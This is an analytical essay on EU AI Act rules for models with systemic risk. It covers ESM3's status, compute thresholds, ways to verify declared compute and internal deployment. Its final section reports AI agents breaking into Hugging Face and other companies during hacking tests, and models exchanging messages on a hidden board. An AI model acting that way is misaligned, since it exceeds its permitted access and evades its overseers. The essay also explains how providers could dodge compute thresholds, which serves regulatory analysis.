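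The same ability to design new proteins could help someone develop a biological weapon. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they have not measured any of the effects. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

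Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and they consider designation the easiest short-term remedy. At about 10^24 FLOP, the model is well below the threshold for the presumption, so the Commission would have to designate it under the criteria in Annex XIII. They point out that the annex lists biological sequences as an example of inputs and outputs, and that recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks.

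Their compute figure is probably wrong for the version they analyse. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The small model would have needed about 165 passes through that data to reach the higher figure, but the 98-billion-parameter model would have needed only two or three, so the figure probably belongs to the largest model. The smallest model, which is the downloadable one, seems to be far below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model.

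The more serious difficulty is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. Recital 98 gives some support to Qureshi and colleagues' broad reading, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality. ESM3 fits that description and can perform several tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure or generating a new sequence. But the Act does not specify whether generality within one scientific field is enough.

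Biologists do use the term that way. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* calls ESM-1b, an earlier model in the series, "general-purpose", though all the tasks involve proteins.

The guidelines favour a narrower reading. The European Commission's reasons for emphasising language fit human language much better than amino acid sequences, even though these are written in letters and could be called text. ESM3 also resembles the specialised weather models that the Commission excludes more than it resembles a chatbot.

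A test based on capabilities would probably lead to the same result. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises a framework that Burden and colleagues proposed in 2025 for identifying general-purpose models. The framework uses four groups of abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. ESM3 may have some of these when it works with proteins, but it cannot follow a written argument or solve an ordinary maths problem.

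Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences does not solve the problem either, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The reference makes sense for a language model that can also read and write such sequences.

The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions, so the Commission could still try to designate ESM3. But if EvolutionaryScale challenged the decision in court, it could cite the Commission's own examples. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model without first showing that it is general-purpose. An amendment would take much longer than a designation but would give the Commission a far firmer legal basis for regulating specialised biological models.

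## Whether compute is the right trigger, and where to set it

The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model yet, so in practice the presumption at 10^25 FLOP determines which models belong to the upper tier. American lawmakers also chose training compute as their trigger but set the threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP. In October 2025, outside experts working for the Commission's research service advised the Commission to adopt the American threshold.

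### Thresholds in the EU and the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026). The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would have exceeded it.

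President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order at least showed such reporting was administratively workable, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a developer had reason to cheat. Three states have since put the 10^26 figure into their own laws.

| Rule | Training compute above | Company condition | Status |
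|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
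| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The California entry follows the statute as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York figures come from the amended bill on the New York State Senate website, and the date it takes effect comes from Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For Illinois, the compute figure comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the revenue condition and date come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

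In all three states, compute alone makes a company a "frontier developer" with light duties, and revenue determines which frontier developers are "large". The revenue figure combines the company and its affiliates for the preceding calendar year, so a company can't avoid being classed as "large" by moving its research into a subsidiary.

The EU and American compute figures are not quite comparable. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention privately generated synthetic data, which the Commission includes, so the same model could have a higher total in the EU than in California. The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the Act mentions only floating-point operations.

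### The case for compute

A regulator that wants to act before a dangerous model reaches the public needs something it can measure before release. Training compute qualifies because a developer has to plan its use of chips before the main training run starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the report that recommends the higher European threshold, adds that outsiders can partly check the figure without seeing the model's design, because the companies that rent out computing power know how much each customer used.

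Compute is also some indication of a model's capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's performance improves with more compute. A company could stay below a threshold by training less, but with current methods it would usually get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold tends not to cover universities and small companies.

Other simple measures do worse than compute. On the size of the training dataset, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argues that the quality of data affects a model's performance and risk more than its volume does. The submission supports compute "for now", as an imperfect proxy that providers have to track anyway to calculate their energy consumption. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in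 AI Regulation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also concludes that compute is currently the most suitable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny.

Most of these defenders want compute to serve as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, for example, treats crossing a threshold as a reason to examine a model more closely, through measures such as reporting and evaluations, to find out how dangerous it is.

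The Act uses compute as more than a first filter. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP acquires all the Article 55 duties at once, before anyone has examined it. A filter that flags too many harmless models wastes some of the regulator's time, but a presumption with the same error rate also imposes substantial costs on providers. The case for a first filter therefore does not fully justify the presumption.

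### Better algorithms

The main objection to a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, cited by Erben and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. The data covered 2012 to 2023, so the rate may have changed since. Erben and colleagues consider the experiments needed to measure it at frontier scale prohibitively expensive, and suggest that the authorities might pay for some of them.

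DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, although Llama's estimated training compute was more than eleven times as large. These were the company's own comparisons, and benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability. A clearer example by 2026 is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is much more capable than Llama 3.1 405B. Its pre-training compute was just below the Act's threshold, while Llama's was far above it. The presumption can therefore apply to the weaker of two models from different years and not to the stronger one.

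Erben and colleagues reply that companies have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce compute. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, which they believe outpaced improvements in algorithms, though they stress the uncertainty. If so, the most advanced models will still be among those trained with the most compute. This seems right for the leading companies, but the argument doesn't cover a company one or two years behind them, which can match last year's most advanced models with far less compute than those models required.

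### Capability that the count leaves out

A model can also become more capable after training ends. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before answering, and generally does better on hard problems when it can write more. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 operations. Reasoning for 100,000 tokens first raises the total to about 10^16. Training compute is the same in both cases, so this hundredfold increase does not affect the model's status under Article 51.

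The compute count reflects part of this capability because it includes the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason. The compute that the provider or its customers later use for each answer would make a poor trigger anyway, because it can change from day to day and nobody knows it before release. Erben and colleagues nevertheless list run-time compute among the developments that have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They also see a worse possibility, in which companies stop training larger base models and get most of their gains from later training that uses little compute. A compute threshold would then no longer work as a preventive measure. They saw no sign of this when they wrote.

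Distillation creates a similar gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher model. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by covering distilled models too. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The definition in the amended law no longer includes them. The drawback of such a rule is that the smaller model's developer may be a different company that cannot know how much compute went into the model whose outputs it used.

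Narrow models such as ESM3 are a further difficulty. The American order covered them with a separate biological threshold. The EU could not do the same just by lowering the threshold in Article 51, which applies only to general-purpose models.

Kashif and colleagues argue that counting floating-point operations may be a poor measure of what neuromorphic chips can do, because these chips imitate the way neurons fire and compute only when a signal arrives. But the language model in the demonstration they cite had only 3 billion parameters and was derived from a conventional model. A frontier model seems unlikely to escape the Act this way soon.

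### Raising or lowering the threshold

Erben and colleagues point out that whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which of two goals it serves. A threshold meant to watch the most advanced models should rise with the compute those models use, while one meant to cover every model that can do certain dangerous things should fall as algorithms improve.

The gap between the two is already more than a thousandfold. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right figure when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. After three years of four- to five-fold annual growth, a threshold that followed the frontier would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27. One that followed algorithmic progress, halving every eight months, would be about 4.4 × 10^23. Either rate may have changed since 2023, but even if both are far from correct, no single number can serve both purposes.

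The Act mostly supports the first goal. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Article 51(3) calls for thresholds that "reflect the state of the art". But some risks do not shrink when a better model appears. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen in 2024, an equally capable model can presumably do so in 2026, even if it is far behind the frontier by then.

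One answer to this is that society may adapt, for example by using newer models to defend against older ones. Erben and colleagues give this as a reason for raising thresholds over time. They also expect a lower threshold to cover many harmless older models, and would rather use other legal tools against capabilities that spread to cheaper models. The argument from adaptation is more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, than for biology, where producing a vaccine takes much longer than generating text.

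The number of models the AI Office can examine also matters. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' forecast for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 has confidence intervals that run from 25 to 2,007 models, too wide for the Office to plan around. For 10^26 FLOP, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports "only a handful" in 2026 and cites unnamed analysts who project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

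Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The analysts project that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would do that for about a year.

### Testing capabilities directly

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so the obvious alternative is to test what models can do. Article 51 already allows this in principle, and the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

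But a model can't be fully tested until it is complete, and by then the provider has spent the money on training and may have been using the model internally for months. Developers also keep reaching the top scores on benchmarks, so any benchmark the Commission wrote into law could soon become useless for distinguishing between strong models. A company that ran its own tests would also have a reason not to try very hard, since a low score would spare it the heavier duties.

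The submission in the German register acknowledges the problem with benchmarks and proposes a capability-based approach as an option alongside compute. But a provider allowed to choose between the two would pick whichever gave it the better result. Capability tests seem more useful as a second step, after compute has identified the models worth testing. They are also needed for models below the threshold, which compute does not flag.

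### A threshold that follows the frontier

Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise as larger runs took place, without anyone having to amend the Act. A relative threshold also fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number.

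A threshold set by this formula would depend on what a few companies chose to reveal. A leading developer could raise it for itself and everyone else by announcing an enormous run. Other developers would find it hard to plan, since a model above the threshold when training began might be below it at the end, or the reverse if the authorities corrected an exaggerated figure. Basing the formula on the trend across many models would make it less sensitive to one announcement, but it would still miss models that match frontier performance with a small fraction of the compute.

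### Looking at the company instead of the model

A trigger could also depend on the company's size. Companies that spend billions on AI research are likely to build the most capable models, whether through huge training runs, distillation or longer reasoning. A rule based on company finances would not need revising each time the methods changed, and an auditor can check revenue far more easily than FLOP.

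None of the American laws relies on size alone. Earlier bills combined compute with cost. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated from average cloud prices at the start of training. As chips improve, $100 million pays for more operations, so the compute needed to meet the cost condition rises to some extent, as it would under a threshold that follows the frontier.

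The first version of the RAISE Act came closer to a trigger based on research spending. The bill text from the New York State Senate defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and had spent more than $100 million on compute. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

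Revenue is the weaker of the two measures. A new company with several billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and still count as small in all three states. A threshold based on compute spending would cover it. But a company can conceal or reclassify its research spending more easily than its sales, and neither measure covers a small team that builds something dangerous cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

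A company-based trigger would probably require the EU to amend the Act. The Commission can change the thresholds in Article 51 and add benchmarks and indicators to it, but a revenue condition would be hard to describe as any of these.

### Combining the triggers

The EU and the states combine compute with other criteria differently. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer has the heavier duties only if it meets both the compute and revenue conditions, so adding the revenue condition can only reduce the number of companies covered. In the EU, either compute or designation is sufficient. Designation can therefore only add models, and the rebuttal is supposed to remove those that do not belong.

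The American design is more predictable, but the European one is better suited to the errors described above because it can account for capable models that needed little compute and mediocre models that needed a lot. That advantage depends on the Commission using its power to designate models. Without designations, the EU has a single compute threshold, as other jurisdictions do, but sets it lower.

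### The Commission's power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider. Algorithmic improvements would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, and increased hardware efficiency a reason to raise it.

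The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty. That duty would be hard to enforce, because the Commission decides what is necessary and has no deadline. Ansari also points out that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment, even though the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months.

A delegated act is much quicker than new legislation. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. That is still about as long as a typical training run of two to six months. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest publishing non-binding projections of future thresholds, so that developers are not surprised by a rule change halfway through training. They recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year but lean towards a permanent expert body that would assess it continuously.

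The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 comes from the same report. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, assembled a pool of 15 experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to help put the model rules into practice. The pool produced six studies, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities. The study by Erben and colleagues appeared on 10 October 2025. It presents its authors' opinion and does not bind the Commission.

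They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that evaluators should concentrate on a manageable number of frontier models. Elsewhere they are less definite, writing that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the goal is to cover a broader range of models.

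Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below the new threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as would Mistral Large 4 on the estimates given earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, would too. It was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. Using the Commission's figure for the A100's peak speed, and assuming 30% utilisation and a run of two to four months, training would have used between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at 60% utilisation for four months, it would have used less than half the threshold.

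| Model | Estimated FLOP | Presumption at 10^25 | Presumption at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 1.2–2.3 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.3–1.4 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, pre-training only | Borderline | No |

It is harder to say which models would remain, because most leading American companies do not publish their training compute. They do have the means to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which xAI had in July 2024, would reach that total in about 39 days at 30% utilisation.

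If the delegated act also applied to existing models, a higher threshold would have one clear benefit. It could remove outdated models such as Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4 from the upper tier, which Article 52 does not seem to allow.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, has 49 billion active parameters and would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, ten times as many as DeepSeek used. A developer working that efficiently could stay below the new threshold for several more generations. Raising the threshold therefore makes sense only if the Commission is also prepared to test and designate efficient models below it.

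The Commission does not seem to have proposed changing the threshold by December 2026. The consolidated text of Article 51 still gives 10^25, five months after the Digital Omnibus could have changed it. California may reconsider its own figure first. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model.

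## Checking the compute a provider declares

A threshold works only if providers report their compute accurately, and the Commission gets its figures from the providers. Ansari notes that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check these figures.

A company that wanted to avoid the upper tier could understate a model's compute or not declare the training run at all. Understatement is easier to investigate, because the AI Office then knows the model exists and can demand documents about it.

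### Comparing the provider's own figures

Besides the compute total, the technical documentation must include the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator calculate the compute in several ways from these details and check whether the results agree. A provider that understated one figure would then have to adjust the others to match.

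Erben and colleagues report that even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two between the hardware method and the parameter method. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Both gaps are far larger than the 30% error the Commission allows providers.

A provider can correctly declare less compute than its chips performed. One cause is that chips repeat some calculations to save memory, and the Commission excludes these repeats from the total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who counted every operation would wrongly suspect this provider of under-reporting.

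The energy figure a provider reports may be of little use for checking its declared compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* predicts that providers will derive the energy figure from their compute estimate. If they do, calculating compute from the energy figure will only reproduce that estimate. For an independent check, the AI Office would need meter readings for the training period.

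### Evidence from elsewhere

Training logs may be the most precise evidence, since they can show how fast the chips ran and how many tokens they processed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records of a run's start and end times, the type of chip used and a checksum of the logs, all tied to a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The signatures would show that nobody had changed the records after signing them, but a provider could still sign false records.

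Cloud companies have their own records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, so this information doesn't depend on the developer's word. But Erben and colleagues warn that these records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The records are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same corporate group.

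Chip purchases are much less precise evidence of training compute. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which together could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours at 40% utilisation. Purchases on that scale show that a company could cross the threshold, but not which of its models did.

Data-centre power use is also a rough guide to training compute. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day (an average of 150 kilowatts). Frontier training runs use far more and are hard to hide from an electricity supplier. But a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

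The regulator could also infer compute from a model's performance, since a surprisingly strong model may have used more compute than its provider declared. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models whose declared compute is well below the threshold. But this test can't distinguish an efficient developer from a dishonest one. It would flag DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, even if DeepSeek's figures are correct.

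Employees may know how much compute a provider actually used. Under Article 87, the EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the Act, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is enough for staff at model providers and cloud companies.

### A worked check

Suppose a provider says it trained a model on 6,000 H100s for 60 days at 30% utilisation. At full speed the chips would have performed 3.08 × 10^25 operations, so the declared total is 9.2 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A cloud company confirms the number of chips and the dates. The total still depends on utilisation:

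| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 30% (declared) | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 32.5% | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold |
| 40% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

All of these are plausible, because developers report widely varying utilisation figures. So even an outsider who knows the chips and dates exactly can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

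The architecture method doesn't settle it either. If the model has 50 billion active parameters and the provider declares 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the hardware estimate. But if the provider actually used 34 trillion tokens, the total was 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and utilisation was about 33%. The provider could therefore stay out of the upper tier by understating tokens by 12% and utilisation by three percentage points, and its figures would still look consistent.

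A genuine meter reading would not help much either. Suppose the data centre used 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, or about 12.1 gigawatt-hours in total over the 60 days. If the AI Office assumed 1.2 kilowatts per chip, it would overestimate the chip-hours by 17%. Even at the declared 30% utilisation, it would then estimate 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

Larger understatements are easier to catch. If the provider had declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the same chips and dates, utilisation would have been below 10%, which is very low for a large pre-training run. The check can also show that a run stayed below the threshold. With 1,900 chips instead of 6,000 over the same dates, the run could not have reached 10^25 FLOP even at 100% utilisation.

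### Finding runs that nobody declared

Wider proposals to oversee AI through chips and data centres are known as compute governance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which organisations with large amounts of compute would have to declare what they own and how they use it, and a verifier would check both.

Cloud companies could report large training runs directly. Software can recognise such runs from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a test in which it identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the customers weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

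"Know your customer" (KYC) checks, which banks already use to prevent money laundering, would also identify who is behind an account. In a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work, as money launderers split deposits. One analysis found that BLOOM's training could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, so cloud companies would have to share information with one another.

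A register of large clusters would also cover companies that own their chips. President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company that trained for six months at 40% utilisation could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 1,600 H100s, so an EU register would need a cut-off about 60 times lower and would include many more owners.

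Once the regulator knows about a cluster, "compute accounting" could help show that no large training run took place on it. The owner documents what the chips did, and the verifier checks whether enough capacity is left over for a hidden run. The records must be very accurate. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10^26 operations a year, so a run of 10^25 operations would use only 8% of that.

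### What became of the American cloud rules

The United States came close to requiring some of this in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required companies to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from, and to identify anyone owning at least 25% of a customer. Companies would have kept these records for two years after an account closed and reported certain large training runs.

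A second proposal, from September 2024, would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing* reports that the Commerce Department had by then collected a first round of answers to a similar mandatory survey of AI developers and compute providers.

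Neither rule appears to have become final. Both relied on Biden's order, which President Trump later revoked. The identity-check rule also relied on a separate 2021 order, but AGORA's March 2025 copy still lists the rule as proposed.

American policy has since concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that US export controls restrict the sale of such chips but don't clearly cover renting them through the cloud. The Act would let the Commerce Department regulate that access. It passed the House on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill is meant to control who can use the chips, so even if it becomes law, it would not tell the AI Office how much compute was used to train any model.

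### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement and rates each on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists some of these mechanisms and what, if anything, the AI Act contains on each.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | In the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a compute threshold | Deployable now | Yes |
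| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable now | No reporting duty for cloud companies |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for rough detection | Only the provider's own energy figure |
| Inspection of data centres | Deployable now | Not under the model rules |
| Customer identification | Near-term | No |
| Register of chips | Near-term | No |
| Tracking a chip's location by software | Near-term | No |
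| Operation counters in chips, secure enough for regulators | Needs research and development | No |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development | No |
| Remote off-switches | Needs research and development | No |
| Training that needs several parties' digital signatures | Speculative | No |

The mechanisms that are ready mostly use information companies already collect. A reliable count of the operations a chip performs would help most with the worked example, but that mechanism is not ready. Nvidia's H100 has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat.

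*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more secure approach, in which chips would issue "receipts" for their work. A developer could combine these to prove that it had never trained a model above a given threshold. A separate processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor what the chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

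In a cryptographic proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, and an inspector would repeat parts of the training to check whether they turn one copy into the next. Ansari finds no system that can do this for a frontier model at a reasonable cost.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and secret or proprietary work may be more advanced. Ansari concludes that domestic regulators can manage with the mechanisms available now, because the least mature ones matter most for treaties between rival states. That is too optimistic for the EU, because much of the compute it would need to check is abroad.

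### Privacy, cost and jurisdiction

Cloud reporting gives a regulator information about what customers do with the computers they rent. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from an American technology think tank, objected that collecting and sharing customer details would create new privacy risks. This objection is strong against the American proposal, which covered foreign customers of any size, but much weaker against Egan and Heim's version, in which the cloud company counts chip-hours without looking at the customer's data or code. Article 78 also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in the information it collects.

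Cloud companies already record most of the necessary data for billing, so the larger cost may be lost business. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that the 522 comments on the American rule included warnings that honest developers would move to foreign cloud companies. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised waiting to monitor AI training until allied countries had similar rules. Europe has more reason than the United States to worry about developers leaving, because they have plenty of capacity elsewhere.

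About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so a European reporting law would need foreign cooperation or enforcement abroad. They suggest that providers instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage records and submit them as evidence. This seems the most useful step available now, since the AI Office has authority over any provider that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Undeclared training runs are also less of a problem here than they would be under a treaty, because a company can't sell a model to European customers without revealing that it exists, even if it hides how much compute it used.

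The EU has even less control over the chips. American companies design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced manufacturing. Europe's main leverage is the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines the most advanced factories need, but restricting sales of those machines would be an extreme way to get more accurate compute reports. Chips with remote off-switches could also leave Europe dependent on whichever government controlled the switch. Some designs would require several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch, but Ansari found none worked out in detail. Europe could avoid that problem by asking for counters that only record operations, without an off-switch.

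## Who counts as the provider, and when a model is on the market

Chapter V applies only to the provider that places a model on the Union market. When a model passes through several companies before reaching a customer, or never reaches one, it can be unclear which company, if any, has the duties.

Under Article 3, a company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The European Commission's examples include offering access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), uploading the model for download, installing it on a customer's servers and building it into a chatbot or mobile app.

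The provider is usually easy to identify. If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and then sells it under its own name, the company is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. When a consortium has a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to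 Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, reports that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. It also reports that, according to outside experts, OpenAI staff had seen models exchanging messages through a hidden board in May and June and had let training continue.

OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before making it public, and Anthropic did the same after its Claude models hacked into three companies during tests. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, citing Reuters, describes both briefings as voluntary. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission has since sent providers its first formal questions about model safety. If the Act covers a model like OpenAI's research model, the company has to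 assess the model's risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Otherwise it has none of these duties, however capable the model is.

Companies often use their best models internally long before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal versions often have weaker safeguards, and that some will comply with any request. Internal versions may also have access that no customer gets, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs. Users, journalists and independent researchers, who would notice problems with a product, never see these versions.

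### What the Act says about internal use

Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons.

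In its guidelines, the European Commission infers the converse of this recital. Its list of ways to place a model on the market includes using the model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union. But the recital only describes cases in which the duties don't apply, which doesn't mean they apply in every other case. A court might also hesitate to call a model "available on the market" when nobody outside the company can use it.

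On the Commission's reading, the Act would cover a model that checks every reply of a commercial chatbot before the customer sees it, but not one that only summarises staff meetings. A model that writes a company's software is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A model writing that much of the code could well be "essential" to the products, although the company could argue that its engineers could do the same work more slowly without it.

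The Commission's broad view of what counts as a single model may matter more. Under this view, a model starts with the large pre-training run and includes every version the provider derives from it. If an internal research version comes from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the model is already on the market. The research exclusion no longer applies, because it covers only the time before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI's research model would therefore be covered if it shared a pre-training run with a model OpenAI sells in the EU. This reasoning would not apply if the research model had its own run and OpenAI never sold anything derived from it.

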